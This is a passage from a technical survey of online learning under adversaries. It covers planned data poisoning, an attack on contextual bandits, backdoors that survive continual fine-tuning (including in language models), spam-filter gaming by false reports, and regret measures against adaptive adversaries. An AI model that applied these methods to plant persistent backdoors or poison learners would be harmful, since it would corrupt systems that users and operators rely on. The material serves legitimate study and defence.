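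| Plan | Delivered on day 1 | "Not spam" share overnight | Delivered on day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send on both days | 200 | 200 of 1,200 | 167 | 367 |
| Report falsely, then send | 0 | 1,200 of 2,000 | 600 | 600 |

Sending at once achieves 200 deliveries on day 1 but also gives the filter 200 correct labels. The patient spammer delivers nothing on day 1 but finishes 233 deliveries ahead. If the provider might close the accounts overnight, the spammer should value day 2 deliveries less. Sending at once is better if a delivery on day 2 is worth less than about 46 per cent of one on day 1.

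Zhang and colleagues treat such decisions as an optimal control problem, the kind that engineers solve when they steer a vehicle with as little fuel as possible. The problem has four parts:

- The state is the learner's current model together with the genuine item that has just arrived, (θ_t, z_t).
- The action is the altered item a_t that the attacker passes on.
- The transition gives the next state: the learner updates to θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, a_t), and the environment draws a new item from P.
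- The running cost g is the weighted sum described earlier, of the model's distance from what the attacker wants and the size of the alteration.

The attacker minimises the expected value of

g_0 + γ·g_1 + γ²·g_2 + …,

where g_t is the cost in round t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The part of the cost that describes the attacker's wishes can take several forms. For steering, it is the distance ‖θ − θ†‖ from a target model. An attacker who only wants the learner to do badly can use −‖θ − θ̂‖, which rewards distance from a good model θ̂. Another choice is the learner's loss on a few special examples that carry the attacker's preferred labels.

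Zhang and colleagues tested two attackers who plan ahead without knowing the future data. One replans every round, as described earlier, and looks a fixed number of rounds ahead. The other uses reinforcement learning before the attack to find a rule for choosing actions, then applies it without retraining. Zhang and colleagues compared them with a greedy attacker, who minimises only the current round's cost, and a clairvoyant attacker, who knows all future data and so serves as the ideal benchmark.

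In a test on artificial data, the learner estimated the centres of two clusters of numbers. The true centres were −1 and +1, and the attacker wanted the estimates to be −3 and +3. After 500 rounds, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no interference and 3,372 with the greedy method. The two planners reached 1,265 and 1,267, within 1 per cent of the clairvoyant attacker's 1,256. They made large alterations early to push the estimates towards the target, and then needed only small ones to hold them there. A check on the size of alterations would therefore be most likely to catch such an attacker near the beginning.

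The pattern was similar on ten tasks with real data, each lasting 300 rounds. In several of them, the planners' total cost was higher after about 50 rounds than if they had done nothing, and it fell below that level only later. The attacker who replanned every round matched the clairvoyant one on the seven tasks where it looked 80 rounds ahead. On the other three, limits on computing time cut this to 20 rounds, and the attacker did not fully find the long-term strategy. The greedy attacker did only slightly better than no attack on every task.

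### When accuracy collapses

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) studies an attacker who changes only labels and wants to influence the learner's long-run behaviour. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Pang and colleagues, in which the attacker poisons batches to cause immediate disruption. In the paper's teacher-student analysis, a "teacher" model replaces the environment and supplies the genuine labels. The learner is the "student", and the attacker wants it to imitate a third model, the target.

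Labels are numbers here, and the attacker replaces each one with a mixture,

(1 − a) · genuine label + a · target label.

The label is genuine when a = 0 and is the attacker's target label when a = 1. The attacker's objective penalizes larger changes at a rate set by C, so 1/C measures the strength of the attack. Let d be the learner's eventual distance from the teacher, scaled so that the learner predicts the genuine labels at d = 0 and the target labels at d = 1.

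For a linear learner that receives very large batches of data, the long-run solution is simple. A constant a eventually produces d = a, so the attacker minimises C·a² + (1 − a)², the cost of the changes plus the remaining distance from the target. The minimum is at

a = d = 1/(C + 1).

As the attack gets stronger, the learner therefore moves smoothly towards the target, but its accuracy drops suddenly. If the attacker wants every label reversed, the learner's weights end up as (1 − 2d) times the correct weights. At C = 1.1, the weights are only about 5 per cent of their correct size, but they still have the right signs, so every classification is correct. At C = 0.9, the signs have reversed and every classification is wrong. An operator who watched only accuracy would see no warning just before the signs reversed.

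Small batches make the change in accuracy more gradual, but they also help the attacker. For normally distributed inputs and batches of P examples, Margiotta and colleagues derive an average distance of

1 / (C · P/(P + 2) + 1).

With C = 1, this value is 0.75 for single examples, about 0.55 for batches of ten and close to 0.5 for very large batches. An attacker who has to apply the same mixture to a whole batch cannot exploit the differences between the examples in it. An attacker who can choose a separate mixture for each example does as well against large batches as against single examples. Clean data that the attacker cannot modify weaken the attack.

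Margiotta and colleagues then attacked four kinds of model, from logistic regression to large image networks, on handwritten digits and on photographs of cats and dogs. In every case, accuracy fell steeply once the attack passed a critical strength. The attacks were greedy and, in the simpler artificial tests, almost as good as clairvoyant ones. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but the two papers define "greedy" differently. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker looks one update ahead and multiplies the benefit of that update by a factor, about 50 in the artificial tests, that reflects how long the learner retains a change and so already includes much of the value of planning.

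Their results assume a fixed data distribution and a learner with no defences. They also do not cover an attacker with a deadline, who may have to stop before the learner stabilises.

### The attacker's moving target

The attackers that Zhang and colleagues study know the learner's update formula and can work out its current model. An attacker without this knowledge has to infer the model from the learner's behaviour, which changes as it learns. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) studies such an attacker. The victim is a contextual bandit, a learner that sees a description of each option before choosing one, such as a system that recommends films. The attacker slightly alters these descriptions before the victim sees them, to make it choose a bad option. The attacker can observe the true descriptions and the victim's choices,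 but not the victim's rewards or internal parameters.

The attacker builds a substitute model that predicts the victim's choices and tests possible alterations on it. Because the victim keeps learning, the substitute goes out of date, so the attacker regularly refits it to a window of recent observations. Choosing the window's length involves the same tradeoff that a learner faces under drift. A short window contains too few observations for a good estimate, while a long one includes choices the victim would no longer make. Waiting longer between refits also increases the substitute's error.

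The attacker is thus also an online learner, with regret measured against the best settings for each attack. Telikani and Gandomi prove that this regret grows more slowly than the number of attacks if the substitute can represent the victim's behaviour exactly. Otherwise, each attack adds a loss that does not shrink with experience. They estimate this loss at about 0.02 per attack, or at most 4 over 200 attacks, which is small compared with the other terms.

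The experiments ran for 5,000 rounds on data from Yelp, MovieLens and a third collection, against five victim algorithms. On average, the victims' regret was 2.8 times as high as under earlier attacks. On the Yelp data, the attack succeeded 79 and 77 per cent of the time against two standard algorithms, 66 per cent against one that chooses partly at random, and 58 and 53 per cent against two designed to resist corruption.

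The analysis relies on the victim gradually becoming more certain and exploring less, which may not happen under drift.

### Influence that survives later training

Persistence matters most to an attacker who has access to the learner only once. Researchers usually study it with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden association between a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and an output the attacker has chosen. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Let S_t be the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's output in round t, and let k be the last round in which the attacker interferes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BadGCL*, define persistence as a constraint on all later rounds:

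S_t ≥ S_k − δ for every t > k,

where δ is the loss of effectiveness that the attacker will tolerate. A second constraint requires the model to stay almost as accurate on ordinary inputs as a model without the backdoor.

Later training on clean data often removes simple backdoors. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, tested backdoors in continual learning, where one model is trained on a series of tasks while trying to stop it from forgetting the earlier ones. Three well-known backdoors in an image classifier all failed after the model had learned two or three new tasks. Guo and colleagues then designed backdoors to last. When the attacker interfered with a single task, these mostly kept success rates of about 90 per cent across six continual-learning algorithms, and the lowest rate was 82 per cent.

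The same contrast appears in language models. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, assume that an attacker publishes a model with a backdoor and has no further access to it. Users then fine-tune the model, first on clean data for the task the attacker targeted, then on programming and mathematics. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a simple backdoor worked 46 per cent of the time at release and never after the first stage. A backdoor built to persist still worked every time after both stages. In the other two models, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, it worked 99 and 100 per cent of the time.

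Users' efforts to preserve a model's abilities can also preserve the backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left the original task out of the second stage, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67 per cent, but accuracy on that task also fell, to 81 per cent. They then mixed in unpoisoned examples from the original task, a common remedy for forgetting. Accuracy recovered to 88 per cent, and the backdoor again worked every time. A detector caught 99 per cent of the inputs with the trigger but also flagged 10 per cent of harmless ones.

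Li and colleagues found a similar effect in models that label the nodes of a network. They let the attacker interfere only in the first of 35 tasks and measured success after the last. In the easier version of the test, the model is given the task each input belongs to and chooses between two labels. In the harder version, it must choose among all the labels it has learned.

| Backdoor | Success, easier version | Success, harder version |
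|---|---|---|
| Best of eight designed for models trained once | 55% | 3% |
| Method of Guo and colleagues, adapted | 83% | 3% |
| Method of Cui and colleagues, adapted | 89% | 68% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 99% | 99% |

A success rate near 50 per cent may mean little when there are only two labels. The second row suggests that an attack that persists in one setting will not necessarily persist in another, although adapting the method to a new kind of data may also have weakened it. These attackers have far more power than a spammer who files false reports, because in the main experiments of all three papers they control at least part of the training process. The results therefore apply most directly to someone who supplies a model or its training code.

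An attacker with access only to data can cause lasting damage, though without the same precision. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker the training images for one task and no access to the model. In one test, the attacker degraded the images of one of the two classes in the third of five tasks. By the end of training, accuracy was 44 per cent on the earlier tasks, compared with 62 without the attack, and 50 per cent on the later tasks, compared with 64. When the model trained on all the data together, the same poison hardly affected the other classes.

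Poisoning the first task did the most harm, but an operator can usually check that task most carefully. Stronger protection against forgetting reduced the relative loss of accuracy on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 per cent but raised it on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 per cent. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, a 2026 defence paper, describes how hard it is for a learner to retain old knowledge, adapt to the new task and avoid fitting corrupted data when it has no access to the data from earlier tasks.

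Tests at the time of an attack cannot show whether its influence will last. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) therefore records whether researchers tested an attack's persistence through further training, and separately whether they tested its persistence against defences.

### Harm that begins later

A persistent attack may do harm from the start, whereas a delayed attack is harmless at first. Backdoors can be both persistent and delayed. Guo and colleagues point out that their backdoors stay dormant until someone uses the targeted task, which makes them harder to detect.

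The training method can also delay an attack's effect, without any trigger at the time of use. Some continual learners train a second model to generate imitations of old data, which they replay to prevent forgetting. Pawlak and colleagues describe a 2023 attack on such learners by Kang and colleagues. The poisoned examples contain a pattern that affects which labels the classifier learns, but the generator does not reproduce that pattern. Once imitations without the pattern replace the original data, the classifier switches labels and forgets more of what it had learned. An operator who undid only the latest update would leave the original poisoning in place.

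## Attackers that react to the learner's past actions

If spammers react to what a spam filter does, the mail recorded while that filter was running can't show how well a different filter would have done. Online learning theorists address this by specifying how the adversary would react to every sequence of actions the learner might take.

### Oblivious, adaptive and memory-bounded adversaries

The standard definitions come from Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. In round t, the learner picks an action u_t, such as a strict or lenient setting, and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. This loss is a function of the current action and all earlier ones:

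ℓ_t(u_1, u_2, …, u_t).

The adversary chooses all these functions before the first round. This doesn't weaken the adversary, because each function already specifies a reaction to every possible history. The only restriction is that the adversary can't revise a function after seeing the learner's current action.

The types of adversary differ in which past actions can affect the loss:

- For an adaptive adversary, the loss can depend on the whole sequence in any way.
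- For an oblivious adversary, it depends only on the current action, so ℓ_t(u_1, …, u_{t−1}, u_t) = ℓ_t(u′_1, …, u′_{t−1}, u_t) for any two histories u and u′.
- For an m-memory-bounded adversary, it depends only on the current action and the m before it, so ℓ_t(u_1, …, u_t) = ℓ_t(u′_1, …, u′_{t−m−1}, u_{t−m}, …, u_t).

An oblivious adversary therefore has memory 0, and an unrestricted adaptive one has unlimited memory. Switching costs are a simple case of memory 1, and they can arise without an attacker. If users complain whenever the filter's setting changes, as well as when its verdicts are wrong, today's loss depends on today's and yesterday's settings but not on earlier ones.

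### What ordinary regret leaves out

Suppose a mail filter can be set to "strict" or "lenient" each day, and spammers flood the provider on the day after any lenient day. The filter's loss is 1 on a flood day under either setting. On all other days, it is 0.2 for "strict" and 0.1 for "lenient". A filter that is lenient for 100 days has a total loss of 99.1. Ordinary regret compares this total with the loss of "always strict" over the same days, floods included, which is 0.2 on the first day and 1 on each of the other 99, or 99.2 in total. By this measure, the lenient filter has no regret. But if the operator had chosen "strict" every day, there would have been no floods and the total loss would have been 20.

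In symbols, ordinary regret against a fixed action v is the expected value of

Σ [ℓ_t(u_1, …, u_{t−1}, u_t) − ℓ_t(u_1, …, u_{t−1}, v)],

summed over all rounds. The second term describes something that cannot happen: the adversary reacts to the actions u while the learner secretly plays v. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that a learner can get low regret in two ways, by keeping its own loss down or by making the alternatives look bad. The lenient filter does the latter.

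They propose to measure policy regret instead, which is the expected value of

Σ ℓ_t(u_1, …, u_t) − min_v Σ ℓ_t(v, …, v).

Here v fills every position, so the comparison includes the adversary's reaction to v. The lenient filter's policy regret is 99.1 − 20 = 79.1. If the adversary is oblivious, earlier actions don't affect the loss, so ℓ_t(u_1, …, u_{t−1}, v) equals ℓ_t(v, …, v) and the two kinds of regret are equal.

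An operator usually can't calculate policy regret from a filter's records, because they don't show how spammers would have reacted to a different setting. Policy regret is mainly useful in proofs and in simulations where researchers can rerun the same attacker against a different filter.

### Punishing the first action for ever

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. The proof by Arora, Dekel and Tewari depends only on the learner's first action. Suppose a filter starts with "strict" or "lenient", each with probability 1/2. The adversary sets the loss in the first round to 0. Every later loss is 1 if the first action was "strict" and 0 if it was "lenient", whatever the filter does afterwards.

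The filter's expected total loss is (T − 1)/2, or about T/2. A filter that always chose "lenient" would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is also about T/2, or about 500,000 over a million rounds. The ordinary regret is zero because both settings have the same loss in any given round.

For other learners, the adversary picks an action that the learner plays first with some probability p, and the policy regret is about pT. A learner that always starts with the same action has p = 1. Choosing the first action at random from K options reduces the regret to about T/K, which still grows in proportion to T. Better learning doesn't help because only the first action matters, and the learner chooses it before getting any feedback. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the argument to games whose state changes with the players' moves, and the ordinary regret is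 again zero.

A real attacker could behave a little like this, for example by testing each mail provider once and keeping a permanent list of those that let the message through. Arora, Dekel and Tewari also describe an adversary that never stops reacting. It targets Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses actions at random and shifts probability towards those with lower losses. The adversary runs its own copy of Exp3 and sets each action's loss equal to its current probability. This pushes Exp3 towards equal probabilities, so with two actions it loses about 1/2 per round. A learner that always chose the same action would lose much less, because the adversary's copy of Exp3 would give that action a smaller and smaller probability, and so a smaller and smaller loss.

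### Repeating each action for a batch of rounds

If the adversary has bounded memory, the learner can wait until the adversary's reaction to its earlier actions has passed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari start from any bandit algorithm whose ordinary regret against adaptive adversaries is at most R(J) after J rounds. They divide the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ greater than m. The algorithm picks one action per batch, the learner repeats it τ times, and the algorithm then receives the average loss as if a single round had passed. The policy regret is at most

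τ · R(T/τ) + T·m/τ + τ.

Each term has a simple source:

1. The algorithm goes through about T/τ batches, so its ordinary regret, measured in average losses, is at most R(T/τ). Every batch stands for τ rounds, hence the factor τ.
2. Ordinary regret compares the learner with one that switches to v at the start of a batch. For the first m rounds, the adversary may still be reacting to the previous batch. After that, the m remembered actions are all v, so the loss is exactly what it would have been if the learner had always played v. The two comparisons thus differ by at most m per batch, or T·m/τ in total.
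3. Fewer than τ rounds may remain after the last full batch, and they cost at most τ.

Many bandit algorithms have ordinary regret of order √J. Ignoring constants, the first term is then √(T·τ), which grows with the length of the batches, while the second term shrinks. For a million rounds and an adversary with memory 1, the bound is as follows:

| Batch length τ | τ · R(T/τ) | T·m/τ | Bound on policy regret |
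|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 100,000 | 103,172 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 | 33,623 |

For T = 1,000,000 rounds, batches of about T^(1/3) = 100 rounds balance the two main terms of the regret bound. Policy regret is then of order T^(2/3) = 10,000, compared with T^(1/2) = 1,000 for ordinary regret without batches. Average policy regret per round still shrinks towards zero as T grows, but more slowly than average ordinary regret. With the constants for Exp3 and two actions included, the recommended batch length is about 47 rounds and the main term of the bound is about 43,000.

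The learner doesn't have to know m, but a longer memory makes the bound worse. With batches of 100 and m = 10, it rises to 110,100. With m = 100, the theorem doesn't apply because the batches must be longer than the memory. A learner that knows m can use longer batches and ignore the first m losses in each. For m = 10, batches of 464 rounds reduce the sum of the three terms to about 44,000.

Batches also slow the learner's response to change. A filter that could change its settings every hour but keeps them for 100 hours may take four days to respond to a new campaign. Arora, Dekel and Tewari extend the theorem to comparison strategies that switch actions up to s times, provided the original algorithm has a regret bound against such strategies. The switches add s·τ to the bound, so with batches of 100 rounds, ten switches add 1,000 rounds' worth of loss, apart from any increase in R.

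Feng and Loh (2018) prove in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* that no algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3) rate in general by more than logarithmic factors, even if the adversary has memory 1 and the learner sees the losses of all current actions. Their adversary assigns the loss for each action one round late and adds a switching cost. The delayed loss depends only on what the learner has already done, so the learner never finds out what loss the other action would have brought. The explicit lower bound is T^(2/3)/(500·log₂ T), which is only about 1 for a million rounds, so the result shows how fast regret must grow but is little guide to its size in practice.

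Stronger assumptions allow a better rate. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains policy regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, in games where the learner sees only part of the state. The result assumes that the opponent reacts by one fixed rule and that small changes in the learner's policy cause only small changes in the reaction. The algorithm keeps each policy for a period, discards the data from the first m − 1 episodes while the opponent adjusts, and abandons the policy early if the data are inconsistent with the model used to choose it. This doesn't conflict with Feng and Loh's lower bound, because their adversary can choose a different loss function in every round. Arora lists non-stationary opponents as an open problem.

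### When the opponent has interests of its own

A learner sometimes has to choose between low policy regret and low ordinary regret, so policy regret is not just a stricter version of ordinary regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* with an example that translates easily into spam filtering. In the spam version, the filter gets a daily score, where higher is better, and spammers go away after two strict days in a row. The next day scores 1/2 if the filter is strict, since it still blocks some valid mail, and 1 if it is lenient. But a lenient day brings the spammers back, and the score is then 0 until the filter has again been strict for two days in a row.

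| Plan | Score over 300 days | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always strict | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Two strict days, one lenient day, repeated | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The figures exclude the first few days. "Always strict" has high ordinary regret because on any single day "lenient" would have scored twice as much. Alternating removes this regret but lowers the score. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that in this game every plan with low policy regret has high ordinary regret, and vice versa. An operator who cares about the score should minimise policy regret.

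The conflict disappears in repeated games if both players pursue their own interests and learn gradually. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call an algorithm stable if changing the last m actions it has observed has little effect on what it does next. For Exp3 and the related multiplicative weights algorithm, these effects add up to at most m·√T over T rounds, as long as m is small compared with √T. With m = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is 10,000, or 0.01 per round. When both players use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret, each player's policy regret exceeds their ordinary regret by at most a constant times this sum. When both players have low policy regret, their play approaches what Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call a policy equilibrium, where neither player could gain by switching to a fixed action, given how the other would react.

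Ordinary regret is therefore a reasonable measure against a competitor who adjusts slowly. It can mislead against a spammer who changes wording as soon as test emails stop getting through, because that spammer is not stable. The 2018 theorem also covers only reactions to the last m actions, so it leaves out slower retaliation.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object that the stability assumption removes much of what makes an opponent adaptive, and they object to comparing the learner only with fixed actions. Their example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator scores 1.0. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy starts by cooperating and then copies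 the other's last move.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and score 0.6 per round. Each has an ordinary regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting would have scored 1.0 in any single round. But the other player would have retaliated, so a permanent defector would have scored 0.2 per round from the second round on. Liu and colleagues define a version of policy regret whose comparison strategy can respond to past moves and change over time. By that measure, tit-for-tat has a regret of at most 0.4 over the whole game, which comes from the chance to defect in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate.

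### An attacker who keeps logs

A spammer can record every verdict the filter has ever given without violating the assumption of bounded memory, which only limits how long the filter's past actions can affect its losses. A spammer who has ten years of logs but plans each campaign using only last week's results has a memory of one week. A spammer who deletes all logs but keeps attacking a provider chosen on the first day, based on the filter's first verdict, has unlimited memory in this sense because that verdict still affects the losses.

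Liu and colleagues prove that an opponent can do lasting harm while looking back only one round, if it can also see its own last move. Their opponent plays a variant of the prisoner's dilemma with two extra moves, A and B:

1. In round 1, the opponent plays A or B, while the learner cooperates or defects.
2. In round 2, the opponent copies the learner's first action if it played A, and does the opposite if it played B.
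3. From round 3 on, the opponent repeats its own last move.

The learner's first action thus determines whether the opponent cooperates for the rest of the game. The opponent knows how likely the learner is to cooperate in round 1, and picks A or B so that permanent defection is at least as likely as permanent cooperation. On a loss scale from 0 to 1, the learner does worse than the best comparison strategy by at least 1/8 per round, or about 125,000 over a million rounds. Batching does not help, because the learner's losses depend on its own first action, so they don't meet the 2012 definition of bounded memory. An attacker could carry information forward in the same way through rented domains or a reused email template.

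One alternative is to assume that the attacker's memory fades. In a version of Arora's model, the influence of an old policy is multiplied by γ each episode. The learner then has to keep a new policy for about log(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes before it can use the data. With T = 1,000,000, this is 146 episodes for γ = 0.9 and 1,451 for γ = 0.99. The wait grows without limit as γ approaches 1, where the attacker forgets nothing.

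Another option is to limit the size of the attacker's reactions. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) allows unlimited memory but assumes that in round t a different history could change the expected loss of any action by at most ε_t. Over any n consecutive rounds, these limits may add up to at most a constant times √n. Ordinary and policy regret can then differ by no more than the sum of the limits, which is at most 1,000 over a million rounds if the constant is 1. This assumption excludes the adversary who punishes the first action forever. It also excludes switching costs of a fixed size, which bounded memory allows, so neither assumption is weaker than the other.

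An operator can partly test for long memory by using the same setting for several weeks after different histories, such as a strict month and a lenient one. If the losses settle at different levels, older actions may still affect them. But drift in genuine mail could produce the same difference, and a patient attacker could hold back until the test is over.

### Seeing the data before adding to it

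How much an attacker gains by adapting depends on the task. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, study a learner that follows the advice of one of n experts each day but has too little storage to keep track of them all. Against an oblivious adversary, storage that grows like a power of log n is enough for average ordinary regret to approach zero, given enough days. Against an adaptive adversary, the learner needs storage of about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 1,000 for a million experts.

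A similar question arises in statistics when a learner has to estimate a distribution from a single dataset. An oblivious attacker chooses a distribution of false items to mix in without seeing the sample, while an adaptive attacker sees the genuine sample before adding items. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) proves that the adaptive attacker is strictly more powerful. Ben-David and colleagues had shown in 2023 that if a learner can estimate every distribution in a family from clean data, it can also do so against an oblivious attacker that adds false items, with an error at most proportional to the share added. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for one family of distributions from that 2023 work, no such guarantee holds against an adaptive attacker, for any amount of data or any constant of proportionality.

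In this family, some items are numbers drawn at random from an unknown finite set, and a few are labels that name the set. With clean data, the learner waits for a label. Suppose the set contains a billion numbers and the sample includes 50 of them. After seeing these 50, the attacker finds a set of 100,000 numbers that contains them all and adds labels naming that set. Both sets now fit the sample. The learner can't tell which labels are false, because if the smaller set were the true one, an attacker could have added labels for the larger. An attacker who had to pick the 100,000 numbers in advance would almost certainly have missed the 50. Genuine labels can be far rarer than the numbers, so a tiny share of false labels can cause a much larger error.

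This doesn't contradict *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. That paper shows that a learner can protect itself against adaptive attackers by collecting a larger sample and using a random part of it, so that the attacker doesn't know which items will count. Lechner and colleagues explain that the size of the larger sample depends on the logarithm of the number of possible values, which has no limit in the family they use. They call their own problem "somewhat contrived". A filter that records only which of 20,000 words an email contains has a finite number of possible inputs, 2^20,000, so their impossibility result doesn't apply to it directly. But the base-2 logarithm of that number is 20,000, so the protection could still require a lot of extra data.

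## Limits on how much the environment may change

Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed action, which is a low standard when the best action changes from month to month. Dynamic regret compares it with a strategy that takes the best action in every round. Research on changing environments usually counts rewards instead of losses. Let μ_t(a) be the expected reward of action a in round t, μ*_t the highest of these, and a_t the learner's action. Dynamic regret over T rounds is the expected value of

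(μ*_1 − μ_1(a_1)) + (μ*_2 − μ_2(a_2)) + … + (μ*_T − μ_T(a_T)).

In the five-day example with strict and lenient settings, the filter's ordinary regret was 6. Its dynamic regret was 9, because it caused 16 complaints and choosing the better setting each day would have caused only 7.

### Why unlimited change defeats every learner

Suppose a fair coin flip in each round determines which of two actions gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 0. The learner has to choose before it sees the result, and earlier flips contain no information about the next one. Any learner is therefore right with probability 1/2 in every round, and its expected total reward over T rounds is T/2. The changing benchmark uses the rewarded action in every round, so its total reward is T. The expected dynamic regret is T/2, or 500,000 over a million rounds.

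Seeing both payoffs after each round would not help the learner, because past flips give no information about the next one. The environment doesn't have to react to the learner, since it could flip all the coins before round 1. Expected regret averages T/2 over all sequences of flips, so for every learner there is at least one fixed sequence on which its expected regret is T/2 or more.

Ordinary regret barely reflects the problem. Over a million rounds, the better of the two fixed actions earns about 500,400 on average, so a learner that guesses has a regret of only about 400.

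### Switches, variation and path length

Guarantees on dynamic regret therefore need a limit on how much the rewards can change. Theorists mostly use one of these:

- the number of switches, meaning rounds in which the expected reward of at least one action changes
- the variation budget V, an upper limit on the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any action's expected reward
- the path length, which is the total distance travelled by the parameters that determine the rewards

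*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) applies the variation budget to bandits. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) uses path length for problems in which a list of weights determines every action's reward. All of these limits apply to real changes in the rewards, so they don't restrict an attacker who falsifies the learner's observations.

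Suppose the expected reward of "strict" rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while that of "lenient" falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If the two expected rewards serve as the parameters, the measures compare as follows:

| How the change happens | Switches | Variation | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 equal steps | 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "Strict" first, then "lenient" | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| There and back 50 times | 100 | 40 | 50 |

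The regret a learner can guarantee depends on how change is measured. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of actions, Wei and Luo give the best possible dynamic regret over T rounds as √(S·T) for S stationary stretches, and as V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T for a variation budget V. If the total variation is 0.4 over a million rounds, the second expression is about 8,400 however the change is spread out. The first is about 1,400 if the change comes in one jump, which makes two stretches, but about 10,000 if it comes in 100 steps and about 100,000 if it comes in 10,000. A limit on switches therefore suits rare jumps, such as a new spam campaign, and a variation budget suits slow drift.

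A variation budget limits the total change but not its timing. The environment may spread the change over the whole period or make all of it in the first third, as in two of the simulations by Besbes and colleagues. If the budget grows in proportion to T, as it must to allow the coin flips, regret does too.

### Forgetting at regular intervals

A learner that knows V can limit its dynamic regret by discarding what it has learned and starting again at regular intervals. Besbes and colleagues divide the T rounds into blocks of B rounds and run Exp3, the bandit algorithm described earlier, separately in each block. The learner can change its action in any round of a block, unlike in the batches used against adversaries with bounded memory.

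The regret within a block has two parts:

1. *Learning cost.* Exp3 has to find the best fixed action for the block. With K actions, this costs at most 2·√(e − 1)·√(B·K·log K), where e ≈ 2.718.
2. *Drift cost.* The best fixed action may not be best in every round. Let V_j be the variation within block j, and suppose that in some round another action beats the best fixed one by more than 2·V_j. Neither action's expected reward can move by more than V_j during the block, so the other action would be ahead throughout. It would then be the best fixed action, which is a contradiction. The gap is therefore at most 2·V_j in any round, and the drift cost at most 2·B·V_j.

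There are T/B blocks if B divides T, and their variations add up to at most V. Total dynamic regret is therefore at most

2·√(e − 1)·√(K·log K)·T/√B + 2·B·V.

Longer blocks reduce the first term and increase the second. For a million rounds, two actions and V = 1, the bound is as follows:

| Block length B | Learning cost | Drift cost | Bound on dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97,612 | 2,000 | 99,612 |
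| 10,000 | 30,868 | 20,000 | 50,868 |
| 100,000 | 9,761 | 200,000 | 209,761 |

Besbes and colleagues set B to about (K·log K)^(1/3)·(T/V)^(2/3), which makes both terms of order K^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), apart from a factor that depends on log K. Here T = 1,000,000 and V = 1, so T^(2/3) is 10,000 and B is 11,151. Including constants, the guarantee is about 0.05 per round.

No learner can improve on this rate in general. Besbes and colleagues prove this by constructing an environment that is also divided into blocks. In each block, one randomly chosen action has an expected reward of 1/2 + ε and the others have 1/2. Noise shifts an average over B rounds by about 1/√B, so if ε is about that size, the learner can't reliably identify the good action before the block ends. It loses about ε per round, or about T/√B in total. The environment uses ε of its budget at each of about T/B changes, so its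 blocks can't be shorter than about (T/V)^(2/3) rounds. For a million rounds and V = 1, this gives 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds, and the good action's advantage is only 0.01. Many barely detectable changes therefore do more harm than one large change that uses the same budget.

In simulations with two actions and a fixed budget of V = 3, regret over T rounds grew roughly in proportion to T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When V grew in proportion to √T, the measured exponent was 0.92, further from the predicted 0.83. The simulations ran for only 3,000 to 40,000 rounds, which may be too few for the predicted rate to show clearly.

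Rewards in the worst-case environment also change unusually abruptly. In *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023), a policy designed for rewards that change smoothly did better than the restart method on both artificial and real data. An operator with good reason to expect seasonal drift can therefore hope for better performance than the general bound guarantees.

### When the amount of change is unknown

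An operator rarely knows V in advance, and a wrong guess raises the bound. If the operator chooses blocks of 10,000 rounds for V = 1 but V is really 10, the bound is about 231,000, compared with about 111,000 for blocks of the right length.

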